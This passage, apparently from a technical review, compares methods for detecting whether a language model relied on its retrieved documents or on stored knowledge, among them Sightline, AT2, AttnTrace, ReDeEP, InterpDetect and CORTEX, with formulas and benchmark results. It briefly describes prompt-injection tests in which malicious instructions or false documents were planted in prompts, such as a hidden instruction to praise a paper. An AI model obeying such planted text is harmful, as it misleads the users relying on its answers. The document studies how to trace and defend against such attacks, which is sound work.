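$W_K$ and $W_V$ are the fixed matrices that produce keys and values, and $W_O$ turns the head's mixture of values into a vector for the residual stream. A change in $x_s$ alters the value at $s$, which gives the term $W_V$. It also alters the key at $s$, which changes how much attention $s$ receives and gives the other term. The factor $\alpha_{ts}$ multiplies both terms, so if the head gives $s$ a thousandth of its attention, the effect of the change is a thousandth of what the rest of the formula gives.

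The same holds across layers. A small change in the document can reach the answer only along a chain of attention weights, and each weight in the chain scales it down. If there is no chain, the effect is exactly zero. Xu and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

Sightline measures only the direct step from the document to the positions that predict the answer. Information can also reach those positions indirectly, through other tokens. For instance, when the question comes after the newsletter, the question's tokens may pick up the mayor's name, and the answer may then get the name from them. On Qwen3-8B, the direct step carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing an input, and adding the two-step routes to the features didn't improve accuracy.

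Hybrid models weaken the argument. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, the hybrid that Xu and colleagues tested, has 42 layers, including 21 state-space layers and only four attention layers. A state-space layer carries a running summary of the text from one position to the next. A document can affect the answer by making the layer discard earlier parts of that summary, regardless of how much later positions read the document. Sightline records only the four attention layers, which give 480 features.

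### Why more attention need not mean more use

The formula gives an upper limit on what a head passes on, and the actual amount can be zero. If the product $W_O W_V$ is zero, a head can put nearly all its attention on the newsletter and still add nothing to the residual stream. Two heads that attend heavily to the newsletter can also cancel each other exactly, if they have the same attention pattern and opposite outputs.

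Faint attention doesn't show that a document went unused, either. Xu and colleagues construct a head that divides its attention between a document and a fixed "sink" position. The document contributes a number $u$, and the head attends to it with weight

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20u}}.$$

The weight is about 0.000000002 at $u = -1$ and almost 1 at $u = 1$, and the model outputs a different token in each case. So the document determines the output, even though the head gives it almost no attention at $u = -1$. Something similar could happen with the pharmacist's question. A head that responds strongly to warnings would give little attention to a report that contains none, and the model might answer "no known interaction" because the warnings are absent.

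Text that a model uses but barely attends to seems to be rare in practice. In Xu and colleagues' data, 11,746 inputs reached Qwen3-8B's output, and each received an attention mass of 0.01 or more from at least 11 heads. The median input received that much from over 1,000 heads. Unused text that attracts attention is probably the more common problem.

It might seem enough to give each head a positive weight, large for informative heads and small for the rest. Another constructed example shows why this can fail. Head A gives 0.6 of its attention to a leaflet and 0.4 to the newsletter. Head C gives all of its attention to the leaflet, and its output is −0.6 times what A's matrices would produce from the same text. If $V(x)$ stands for what A's matrices make of a text $x$, the two heads together add

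$$0.6\,V(\text{leaflet}) + 0.4\,V(\text{newsletter}) - 0.6\,V(\text{leaflet}) = 0.4\,V(\text{newsletter}).$$

The leaflet's effect has cancelled out, even though both heads attended to it more than to the newsletter. Any score that never falls as attention rises will therefore rank the leaflet at least as high as the newsletter. Subtracting C's attention from A's gives −0.4 for the leaflet and 0.4 for the newsletter, which correctly ranks the newsletter higher. To do this, the readout needs negative weights for some heads, and it has to learn which ones from labelled examples.

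The example shows only what is possible, since nobody designed the heads of a real model to cancel each other. But when Xu and colleagues constrained the readout so that more attention could never lower its score, its AUROC on development data dropped from 96.5 (out of 100) to between 91.4 and 92.2. The constrained readout kept most of its ability to rank answers, but some of the information lies in heads where more attention is evidence that the documents were not used.

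### Other ways to combine the heads

The idea of a trained readout over separate heads is older than Sightline. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, used one to find statements that a model's documents don't support. For each head and each answer token they computed the *lookback ratio*

$$\text{LR} = \frac{A(\text{context})}{A(\text{context}) + A(\text{new})},$$

where $A(\text{context})$ is the head's average attention per token of the supplied text and $A(\text{new})$ is its average per token of the answer so far. A head that gives 0.6 of its attention to a 2,000-token report and 0.2 to 20 answer tokens has averages of 0.0003 and 0.01, and hence a ratio of about 0.03. The report got three times as much attention in total, but spread over a hundred times as many tokens.

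The ratio treats all the supplied text as one block, so it can't show which document mattered. It also fails on very short answers. At the first answer token there is no earlier answer text to average over, and *LEMON* (2026), a later method for monitoring language models through their attention, sets the missing average to zero. This makes the ratio 1 for every head, so it provides no information about a one-token answer such as "Yes".

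Chuang and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's own answers, in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported passages. A lookback readout trained on question answering reached an AUROC of 85.3 on news summaries, and one trained on summaries reached 82.0 on question answering. Readouts trained on the hidden states of the 28th layer scored 83.6 and 84.7, so neither kind of evidence was clearly better. In a harder test on fixed eight-token chunks, the lookback readouts fell to about 66 and the hidden-state readouts to about 58.

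Chuang and colleagues also found that heads with positive weights and heads with negative weights were both useful. More attention to the context counted towards the verdict "supported" when a head's weight was positive and "unsupported" when it was negative. On the summaries, the 100 heads with the largest positive weights scored 75.4 and the 100 with the largest negative weights scored 74.4, while the 100 with the largest weights of either sign scored 82.8. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the negative heads keep an answer consistent with itself and so need to attend to the answer's own words.

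*AttnTrace* instead averages attention over all the heads. It is designed to find passages in a long prompt, such as a hidden instruction to praise a scientific paper, that caused a malicious output. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) noticed that attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, often full stops, where they suspect the model collects the meaning of the sentence. AttnTrace therefore scores each passage using only its five most attended tokens.

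Another problem is that passages supporting the same answer compete for attention. If $m$ tokens have identical keys, a head gives them equal weight, so each can get at most $1/m$ of its attention. AttnTrace runs the replay 30 times, each time with a random 40% of the passages, and averages the scores. If five passages carry the same false claim, a typical run includes only two of them, so each can get a larger share of the attention.

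AT2, from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, keeps the heads separate. It starts from the same mean attention mass as Sightline, gives each head one learned coefficient $\theta_h$, and scores a passage $S$ as

$$\tau(S) = \sum_h \theta_h\, \bar m_h(S).$$

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from 2,000 training examples. They deleted random parts of each prompt 32 times and chose the coefficients that best predicted the change in the answer's probability. This takes 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once and needs no labels. Afterwards, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one forward pass.

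In one example from the AT2 paper, Phi-3.5-mini had to find the kicker's shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. A head in layer 19 attended to the three distances (27, 21 and 25 yards). Two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words, and averaging all the heads gave the highest score to an apparently arbitrary token. On the answers of Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 predicted the effects of removing text about as well as methods that run many new deletions for every answer. Simple averaging did quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini.

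Learned coefficients may not carry over to other tasks. Wang and colleagues planted either malicious instructions or false documents in Llama-3.1-8B's prompts, then compared the methods on its answers. Each method selected five passages, and precision is the share of those that were malicious.

| Method | Malicious instructions (MuSiQue) | False documents (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all heads and tokens | 0.77 | 0.75 |
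| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.95 |

AT2 did better than plain averaging on the instructions but worse on the false documents. Wang and colleagues suggest that the important heads may differ between tasks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had instead found that coefficients learned from a general collection of prompts worked about as well as those learned for a specific task. But they tested ordinary question answering and summarisation, and a document written to deceive the model may involve other heads.

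This test also suits a method that only has to rank passages. Every prompt contained malicious passages, so naming five was always reasonable. Detecting whether an answer relied on any supplied document instead requires a cut-off that still works when the answer relied on none.

### How accurate Sightline is

Xu and colleagues tested that kind of yes-or-no verdict on their collection of open-source programs. These programs insert retrieved documents and other kinds of values into prompts. The accuracy figures combine all kinds, so Sightline may be more or less accurate on retrieved documents alone.

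Xu and colleagues had a language model read the surrounding code and propose a plausible value for each input, instead of recording real ones from users, because running thousands of programs would have required their access keys, services and users. Three of the researchers judged 95 of 100 such values plausible. A "retrieved document" in this collection may therefore be text that a language model invented to suit the program.

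The readouts were trained on one collection of programs and tested on another. The test set had 4,918 inputs per model from 2,103 repository families (a repository together with its copies), and none of these repositories appeared in the training data. Four open models answered the prompts, and each then processed its own answers. The scores are Macro-F1, out of 100, against the language-model panel's judgments of reach.

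| Method | Qwen3-8B | Granite 4.2 3B | Gemma 4 E2B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 86.0 | 84.1 | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Replacing the text | 80.2 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 78.7 |
| ContextCite | 76.6 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| Leave-one-out removal | 77.5 | 77.5 | 78.8 | 75.2 |
| AT2 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| Hidden-state readout | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.0 | 71.5 |
| AttnTrace | 65.5 | 65.2 | 66.2 | 70.3 |

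Always answering "used" would again score about 47. On the three ordinary transformers, Sightline scores 4.5 to 6.2 points higher than the best alternative, which is to replace the text. The 95% confidence intervals for these leads run from 1.7 to 9.1 points. On Nemotron, the hybrid, Sightline leads ContextCite by only two points, which could be chance.

Part of Sightline's advantage might come from the training labels, since removal and replacement use them only to set a cut-off. Xu and colleagues therefore gave every competing method a logistic readout trained on the same labels, with the lengths of the prompt, input and output and the number of inputs as extra features. All of them still scored at least 3.2 points below Sightline. The lengths and counts alone scored 64.0 to 65.6, so a detector can score fairly well without any information about what the model did with the text.

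Sightline lost 6.6 to 13.7 points when Xu and colleagues averaged the heads within each layer, but at most 2.3 points when they used only one of the three statistics. AT2 also keeps the heads separate, yet it reached only 75.8 to 81.0 after retraining on the reach labels. Since one statistic is nearly as good as three, most of the remaining difference between AT2 and Sightline probably comes from the logarithm, which AT2 doesn't use.

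The hidden-state readout is weaker evidence about hidden states in general, because it pooled the hidden states of two layers over the whole input and over the answer positions, and other layers or positions might have worked better. Xu and colleagues also implemented all the competing methods themselves, and AttnTrace was designed for a different task. But they used the same code and settings for every model and chose every cut-off by the same rule.

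Asking the model directly, a simpler method than reading its attention, didn't work here. Given the question the panel answered, Qwen3-8B output "yes" for more than 98% of inputs, which gives a Macro-F1 of about 50. Sightline takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call on a single 48 GB graphics card. All these figures are for models reading their own answers, and a surrogate reading another model's answer may make further errors.

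### The objection that attention is not explanation

Researchers have argued for years about whether attention weights explain what a model does. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared the weights with gradients and with the effects of removing words. They also shuffled the weights and searched for very different ones that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), attention often didn't correlate with gradient-based importance, and such alternative weights often existed. The argument is that if a very different pattern of attention gives the same output, the original pattern can hardly be the explanation.

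Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. They also found alternative attention weights, but those weights did badly on a simple diagnostic test of their usefulness, which suggests that the original weights had captured something real. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

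Most of this debate concerned text classifiers with a single attention mechanism, so the experiments don't transfer directly to a model with a thousand heads. The disagreement with gradients is also less damaging than it looked, since gradients vanish on confident answers. But a heatmap of one head, or of the average across heads, can still mislead because some heads attend to words that have nothing to do with the answer, as the football example shows.

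Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept that averaged attention is unreliable, so they learn which heads to trust and then check the scores against the effects of removal. This makes the usefulness of attention an empirical question. Xu and colleagues reply that their routing result concerns *flow*, the paths along which information can travel, whereas the debate was about importance. This defends the theorem well, but it doesn't cover the verdict that a document was used, because their own constructed heads show that heavy attention can have no effect. That verdict depends on how well the readout agrees with the labels.

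Those labels are the weak point for an outsider interested in internal use, because they record reach instead. In the Paris example, the panel would very probably label the document as used whether the model copied the word or recalled it. Even if the two cases produce different patterns of attention, training on these labels gives a readout no incentive to distinguish them.

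## Scoring document use against stored knowledge

Labels for reach don't distinguish a copied answer from a recalled one. Other work tries to tell them apart by scoring how much the model uses the document and how much it uses stored knowledge, then comparing the scores. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) began this work in *ReDeEP* to find out why models *hallucinate* (write things the documents contradict or don't support) even when the prompt contains good documents.

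The scoring method links each source of an answer to a different part of the transformer. Attention heads bring in information from the document, because they move information between positions. Feed-forward layers, which earlier research found to store facts, add stored knowledge. In a hallucinated answer, the text that the heads attend to should therefore have little in common with the answer, and the later feed-forward layers should change the prediction a lot. This division is rough, because recalling facts also requires attention, and a feed-forward layer may be processing information that a head has just copied from the document.

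### The two scores

The *external context score* measures how closely the answer resembles the part of the document that a head attends to most. One version works on single tokens and another on chunks, such as sentences. The chunk version is the one that researchers later ran on a surrogate. For an answer chunk $r$ and one attention head, it works as follows:

1. Average the attention weights from the tokens of $r$ to the tokens of each document chunk.
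2. Select the document chunk $c^*$ with the highest average.
3. Convert $r$ and $c^*$ into vectors $e(r)$ and $e(c^*)$ with an *embedding model*, a separate model that gives texts of similar meaning similar vectors.
4. Compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{ECS} = \frac{e(r) \cdot e(c^*)}{\|e(r)\|\,\|e(c^*)\|}.$$

The *parametric knowledge score* measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. It relies on the *logit lens*, which treats a hidden state from the middle of the model as if it were the final one and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Let $p$ be these probabilities just before the feed-forward layer, $q$ the probabilities just after it, and $m = (p+q)/2$ their average. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

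$$\text{PKS} = \frac12 \sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{m_v} + \frac12 \sum_v q_v \ln\frac{q_v}{m_v},$$

averaged over the tokens of the chunk. It is 0 if the layer changes nothing and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if the two distributions don't overlap at all.

In an example with invented numbers, the answer is "The mayor is Elena Moretti" and the document is a council newsletter of three sentences. A head's average attention to the sentences is 0.001, 0.004 and 0.002, so it selects the second, "Voters elected Elena Moretti mayor in May." If the embedding model gives the answer the vector (0.8, 0.6) and this sentence the vector (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, the external context score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

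Now suppose the surrogate has stored the name of the previous mayor, Marco Rossi. Just before a late feed-forward layer, the logit lens gives "Elena" a probability of 0.9 and "Marco" 0.1. Just after it, they have 0.3 and 0.7. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4, and the score is

$$\frac12\left(0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}\right) + \frac12\left(0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.6} + 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.4}\right) \approx 0.205.$$

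Here the layer pushed the prediction towards the stored name. But the formula is symmetric, so a layer that moved the prediction from "Marco" to "Elena" would also score 0.205, even though that change favours the name in the newsletter. The parametric knowledge score measures how far a layer changed the prediction, and attributing that change to memory is an added assumption.

The external context score has a different problem, because it uses attention only to choose a chunk and ignores how much attention the chunk received. If the head in the example gave the newsletter a thousandth as much attention, it would still select the second sentence and score 0.96. If a document consists of a single chunk, every head of every surrogate selects it, so the score is the same for all of them. The score then measures only the similarity between two texts according to the embedding model, which is closer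 to support than to internal use.

### What the scores showed in Llama models

Sun and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people had marked the unsupported passages. For 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the external context score was higher on average for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones. In the later feed-forward layers, the parametric knowledge score was higher for the hallucinated answers.

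The heads that best separated truthful from hallucinated answers were often *copying heads*, whose weights tend to make the model repeat whatever token they attend to. A head's copying strength correlated moderately with the gap in its context score between the two kinds of answer (0.41) and with how well that score tracked the labels (0.46). Hallucinations seemed to come more from the model losing information the heads had picked up than from the heads ignoring the right passage. This is a good reason to compare the attended text with the answer rather than rely on attention weights alone.

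Sun and colleagues then added noise to the attention of the copying heads and, separately, amplified the late feed-forward layers. Both changes affected the likelihood of truthful answers more than the same changes to other heads and layers. So these components matter for truthful answers, but the experiment doesn't establish that the scores measure how much an answer depends on them. Sun and colleagues call the scores "intuitive proxies" that may not be exact.

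ReDeEP, the resulting detector, takes a weighted sum of the parametric knowledge scores of the selected late layers and subtracts a weighted sum of the external context scores of the copying heads. Its chunk-level version reached an AUROC of 0.75 on Llama-2-7B's answers and 0.82 on Llama-2-13B's, compared with 0.70 and 0.80 for SAPLMA, a plain classifier on hidden states. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that the two methods perform about equally well on RAGTruth. Separating the two sources is therefore probably more useful for explanation than for accuracy, and the explanation depends on what the scores actually measure.

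### InterpDetect

*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used both scores on answers from a closed model, GPT-4.1 mini. The surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters. The questions came from FinQA, a dataset about the financial reports of large American companies, and each prompt included the relevant part of a report.

Tan and colleagues needed labels to train a detector. They used LettuceDetect, an existing hallucination detector, to mark the unsupported passages in 3,000 answers, and two language models to judge each answer as a whole. They kept the 1,852 answers for which at least one model's verdict matched LettuceDetect's. They then split these answers into 7,799 spans, mostly sentences, of which 3,393 were labelled as hallucinated.

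Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers of 16 heads, so each span had 476 features: 448 external context scores and 28 parametric knowledge scores. Removing constant, duplicate and highly correlated features left 341. Tan and colleagues tried four kinds of readout and chose a *support vector classifier*, which fits the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. Its F1 on held-out spans was 76.6 out of 100. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 99.8 on the training spans but only 75.1 on the held-out spans, so it had largely memorised its training examples.

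The detector labels an answer as hallucinated if it flags any span in it. On GPT-4.1 mini's answers, it had a precision of 62.90, a recall of 93.98 and an F1 of 75.36. GPT-5 had an F1 of 76.92 when it was given the report, the question and the answer and asked whether the report supported the answer.

These two F1 scores are close, but the errors behind them are very different. The paper doesn't print the underlying counts, but they can be calculated from recall and precision. Every detector's recall in the comparison is a multiple of 1/83, so the test almost certainly contained 83 hallucinated answers, and the precision then gives the number of false alarms.

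| Detector | Hallucinated answers caught, of 83 (arithmetic) | False alarms (arithmetic) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterpDetect | 78 | 46 | 75.36 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 55 | 5 | 76.92 |
| RAGAS (uses GPT-4.1) | 64 | 21 | 76.19 |
| TruLens (uses GPT-4.1) | 80 | 83 | 65.04 |
| Qwen3-0.6B as judge | 26 | 7 | 44.83 |

InterpDetect missed five hallucinated answers and GPT-5 missed 28, but InterpDetect raised nine times as many false alarms. It also did far better than asking Qwen3-0.6B directly, so the small model's internals, together with the embedding model and the trained readout, provided information that was missing from the small model's own verdicts.

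Calculating the false-alarm rate requires the number of clean answers in the test, which neither the paper nor its appendices give. In the table, TruLens has 83 false alarms and InterpDetect has 46. The test therefore had at least 83 clean answers, and InterpDetect's rate was at most 46/83, or 55%. The project's code repository, Pegasi AI's *InterpDetect*, has 1,176 test questions before uncertain labels are filtered out. If the published test came from that set, it had at most 1,093 clean answers, and InterpDetect's rate was at least 4%. A range of 4 to 55% is of little help in deciding whether to use the detector.

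Tan and colleagues suspect that noisy labels caused the many false alarms, because the training data included passages that LettuceDetect had marked with low confidence. The rule for combining spans probably contributes too. The training answers average about four spans. If the detector had an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each clean span, it would flag 34% of clean four-span answers ($1 - 0.9^4$) and a larger share of longer ones.

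The detector's F1 was 74.68 on Qwen3-0.6B's own answers, slightly lower than on GPT-4.1 mini's. This suggests that detection was no worse when the surrogate read another model's answers, but F1 depends on the share of answers that are hallucinated, which may differ between the two tests. It is also unclear which model wrote the training answers. The paper implies that Qwen3-0.6B did, but the sample commands in the repository generate them with GPT-4.1 mini. If the published detector came from those commands, it was trained on the closed model's answers, and the test is weaker evidence that it would work on a model whose answers were not in its training data.

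### What the labels record

All these figures measure how well the detector finds hallucinations, but a hallucinated answer can still rely on the document. In an example from the paper's appendix, a question asks for the growth in operating income of a business segment called CCG, and the answer divides −2,161 by 10,327 and gives about −20.7%. The correct result is −20.9%. LettuceDetect marked the formula and the result as hallucinated, and both judges agreed that the answer was hallucinated. The answer refers to "the values provided", and if its two numbers come from the report, the model used the report and then miscalculated. An answer with invented numbers would get the same label.

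### The missing copying heads

Before training the detector, Tan and colleagues checked whether ReDeEP's findings held in Qwen3-0.6B. Much of the pattern did. Every head's context score was higher for truthful answers, and the later feed-forward layers had higher parametric knowledge scores for hallucinated ones. But they did not find the link between copying heads and context scores, so they used all the heads and left the selection to the readout.

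Possible reasons include the smaller model (Qwen3-0.6B is less than a tenth the size of Llama-2-7B), the financial texts, and Tan and colleagues' use of a measure of copying that takes less compute and correlates with the full one but isn't identical to it. The detector can work without the link, but ReDeEP's explanation is harder to defend, because it proposed that copying heads carry the document's content into the answer. If heads that don't copy have equally informative context scores, those scores may only reflect how similar the answer is to the report.

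*FACTUM* (2026) objects that ReDeEP's context score covers the entire prompt, so the instructions and the user's question dilute the signal from the documents. The formula in ReDeEP covers only the retrieved text, but in InterpDetect's published example the first chunk is the instruction to answer from the context. An attention head can therefore select that instruction as its "document", and the score then compares the answer with a sentence that contains no financial information. *FACTUM* also considers the logit lens an unreliable guide to the residual stream.

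### Whose reliance the scores measure

Tan and colleagues base their use of a surrogate on the assumption that an answer grounded in retrieved text should depend more on that text than on stored knowledge. They call this assumption "model-agnostic" and conclude that any model's internals can show how far an answer relies on its context.

When a surrogate model replays a closed model's prompt and answer, its scores depend only on the surrogate and that text. Suppose two closed models receive the same prompt containing a pharmacist's safety report, and both give the same warning about metronidazole, word for word. One copied it from page 12 and the other recalled it from training. The surrogate processes identical text in both cases and produces identical scores, so no readout built on those scores can distinguish the two models.

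Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, give a more defensible reason for using a surrogate. They treat hallucination as a mismatch between an answer and its source, whichever model wrote the answer. On this view, the surrogate is used to check whether the source supports the answer, and it doesn't need to resemble the closed model. They tested seven open models in this role on RAGTruth, whose answers come from six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All seven had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84, although the largest has eighteen times as many parameters as the smallest.

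Not all of that accuracy comes from the readers' internals. One of the eighteen features is the verdict of a separate hallucination detector, and two others compare the length and wording of the answer with those of the source. The feature closest to the parametric knowledge score is the size of each feed-forward layer's output. High values went with hallucination in the first collection, but the relationship reversed in a second collection with longer documents. Singh and colleagues think that longer sources make the reader rely less on memory and more on context. Whatever the cause, the reversal makes this feature a poor measure of stored knowledge.

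A more direct test of such scores is whether they behave as measures of use should. In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) point out that the work on ReDeEP related its scores to hallucination but never to actual use. They propose two replacements. For document use, they compare the model's next-token probabilities given the real documents with those given random ones. For stored knowledge, they measure how late in the layers the model settles on its prediction. They then derive four predictions, including that the document score should be higher with documents than without, and that the stored-knowledge score should be higher without them. All four predictions held in four open models.

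This validation is better than ReDeEP's but still fairly lenient. The predictions concern averages over more than 65,000 tokens, where even a slight difference is statistically significant, and a score can have the right average while being wrong about many individual answers. Two of the predictions also rely on assumptions about how much knowledge a task requires, for instance that summarising a text involves more document use than answering a question about it.

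Yeh and colleagues also had six open models read answers from seven models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four of the six readers. Models were not consistently better at detecting hallucinations in their own answers. For example, Llama-2-7B did at least as well as Llama-3-8B on Llama-3-8B's answers. Almost any open model will therefore do for hallucination detection, but the result casts some doubt on whether the scores measure internal use of the documents. A model rereading its own answer largely repeats the computation that produced it, so a score of internal use should be more accurate there. If it isn't, either the reader and the answering model process the documents very similarly or the score reflects properties of the text that any reader would pick up.

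*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested ReDeEP on RAGTruth answers written by the same model that read them, and then on answers from all six models. With Llama-2-7B as the reader, the AUROC barely changed, from 0.747 to 0.737. With Llama-2-13B it fell from 0.798 to 0.727. Chen and colleagues suggest that the larger model's parametric knowledge score is less informative about text that another model wrote. The drop is some evidence that scores from a model reading its own answers reflect something specific to that model, but the full set also contains different answers, which may be harder to judge.

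On TRIVIA+, a new collection with much longer documents and no Llama answers, ReDeEP scored only 0.593 and 0.600. Between 14 and 22% of the answers were too long for a graphics card with 95 GB of memory and received a neutral default score, which probably explains part of the drop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.766 on the same collection when Chen and colleagues asked it to check each answer against the documents. An outsider who only needs to know whether the documents support an answer should try a capable judge before building a detector from a surrogate's internals.

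## Comparing hidden states with and without the documents

The external context and parametric knowledge scores come from a single replay with the documents in the prompt, so they can't show what the surrogate would have computed without the documents. The likelihood difference compares two replays but keeps only one number per token. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) instead compares hidden states, each of which has thousands of numbers.

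The researchers want to find the unsupported tokens in an answer. They expect adding the documents to change the surrogate's hidden state more strongly and coherently at a supported token than at one the answering model made up.

### How CORTEX works

CORTEX has five steps:

1. The surrogate replays the question, the documents and the recorded answer, and then replays the question and the answer without the documents.
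2. For each answer token $i$, CORTEX takes the hidden state after the last layer in both replays and computes the difference, $\Delta h_i = h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}}$.
3. It estimates how much of this change arrived through earlier answer tokens, and subtracts that estimate to get a second vector, $c_i$.
4. A small neural network turns $\Delta h_i$ and $c_i$ into a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means "unsupported".
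5. CORTEX smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens.

The answer is the same in both replays, so much of what the two hidden states contain about the token itself should cancel in the second step. The surrogate uses the final-layer hidden state at a token's position to predict the next token, so the difference at "Elena" mostly reflects how the council newsletter changes the surrogate's prediction of "Moretti". This probably matters little in a long passage, but in a one-word answer the difference mostly reflects changes in the surrogate's prediction of what follows that word.

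The third step deals with facts that an answer repeats. As with the likelihood difference, the newsletter changes little at a second mention of the mayor, because the surrogate can copy the name from the first. CORTEX estimates the indirect influence by adding up the differences at earlier answer tokens, each multiplied by the attention that token $i$ pays to it:

$$\overline{\Delta h}_i = \sum_{j<i} \alpha_{ij}\, \Delta h_j, \qquad c_i = \Delta h_i - \overline{\Delta h}_i .$$

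The attention weights come from the replay with the documents.

For a two-token example, suppose the answer is "Elena Moretti", each name is one token, and hidden states have only two numbers. The differences are $\Delta h_1 = (2.0, 1.0)$ at "Elena" and $\Delta h_2 = (0.3, 0.1)$ at "Moretti". No answer token comes before "Elena", so nothing is subtracted and $c_1 = (2.0, 1.0)$. If "Moretti" pays 0.4 of its attention to "Elena", then

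$$\overline{\Delta h}_2 = 0.4 \times (2.0, 1.0) = (0.8, 0.4), \qquad c_2 = (0.3, 0.1) - (0.8, 0.4) = (-0.5, -0.3).$$

If the second token had the same difference but its attention weight on the first were only 0.05, the estimate would be (0.1, 0.05) and $c_2$ would be (0.2, 0.05). The documents have the same small effect at the second token in both cases, but that token draws heavily on a strongly affected word only in the first case. The classifier can distinguish the two cases because it receives both $\Delta h_2$ and $c_2$.

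The estimate is rough. An attention head passes on values that it computes from the hidden states of the layer below, whereas CORTEX adds up differences from the last layer. The formula also has a single weight for each pair of tokens, although the surrogate has many heads. The justification for the formula is that it improves the results.

The classifier has two hidden layers, with 256 and 128 units. With Llama-3.1-8B as the surrogate, it receives 8,192 numbers per token, 4,096 from each vector. Furumai and colleagues trained it on tokens labelled as supported or unsupported, giving extra weight to the unsupported ones because they are rarer.

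Smoothing helps because annotators mark whole phrases, whereas the classifier's scores jump from token to token. CORTEX assumes that each token has the same label as the one before it with probability 0.993. It then computes the probability that each token is unsupported, given the scores for the entire answer. If three consecutive tokens score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the middle score rises to about 0.95, because two label changes in a row would be very unlikely. But smoothing can also merge two unsupported phrases and flag the supported words between them.

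### How well CORTEX finds unsupported tokens

Furumai and colleagues tested three surrogates on two datasets, RAGTruth and HalluRAG. They used only the question-answering part of RAGTruth, in which people had marked the unsupported passages by hand. In HalluRAG, GPT-4o judged whole sentences, so every token in an unsupported sentence counts as unsupported. Some HalluRAG prompts contain irrelevant documents.

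They report AUROC and *average precision*, which averages the precision over the possible cut-offs. Random scores give an average precision close to the share of unsupported tokens. A baseline that did no better than guessing scored about 0.05 on RAGTruth and 0.27 on HalluRAG, so roughly one token in twenty is unsupported in RAGTruth and one in four in HalluRAG.

| Surrogate | RAGTruth: AUROC | RAGTruth: average precision | HalluRAG: AUROC | HalluRAG: average precision |
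|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.928 | 0.569 | 0.836 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.937 | 0.594 | 0.843 | 0.750 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.924 | 0.547 | 0.823 | 0.731 |

The high AUROC on RAGTruth overstates how well the detector finds unsupported tokens. Supported tokens are so common there that false alarms on even a small fraction of them can outnumber the correct detections, which is why the average precision is below 0.6.

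With Qwen3-8B on RAGTruth, the plain differences had an average precision of 0.473. Adding $c_i$ raised it to 0.534, and smoothing raised it to 0.594.

The second replay, without the documents, matters less than the main comparison suggests, because only CORTEX's scores were smoothed in that comparison. Furumai and colleagues also smoothed the scores of two competitors that read only the replay with the documents: SAPLMA, a plain classifier on hidden states, and RAGLens, which picks out features of the hidden states that are associated with hallucination. With smoothing, RAGLens had an AUROC of 0.927 to 0.930 on RAGTruth, slightly above CORTEX with Llama and Mistral as surrogates and slightly below it with Qwen. CORTEX's average precision was still 0.02 to 0.09 higher. On HalluRAG, RAGLens had the higher average precision with two of the three surrogates. A single replay therefore seems to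 contain most of the information that CORTEX uses to rank tokens.

CORTEX scores a whole answer by taking the highest score among its tokens. On RAGTruth, this gave an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91, compared with 0.88 to 0.90 for RAGLens. On HalluRAG, another method did better with every surrogate. The competing methods had an advantage because they were trained on labels for whole answers, which CORTEX doesn't use.

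CORTEX is meant for closed models, but the results are weak evidence of how well it works on them. Furumai and colleagues write only that "various LLMs" produced the answers, and they treat all of these as closed. If each of RAGTruth's six models answered every question, as the size of the test set (900 answers) suggests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote a third of the answers. The paper doesn't report results for each model separately, so CORTEX could be considerably better or worse on the GPT answers than on the rest.

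As with the other hallucination detectors, the labels record whether the documents support the answer, not whether the model used them. In one of the paper's examples, an answer adds sensible advice that isn't in the documents, and CORTEX flags it. Furumai and colleagues consider this correct for a customer-service system that may answer only from approved documents.

### Probes trained to tell reading from recall

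Training a classifier to recognise the source itself requires examples in which the source is known. Boer and colleagues created such examples by making sure that the model had only one source available. They worked with three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated the following procedure for each:

1. They collected Wikipedia passages and selected up to three names in each, such as King Henry III in a passage about the Battle of Evesham.
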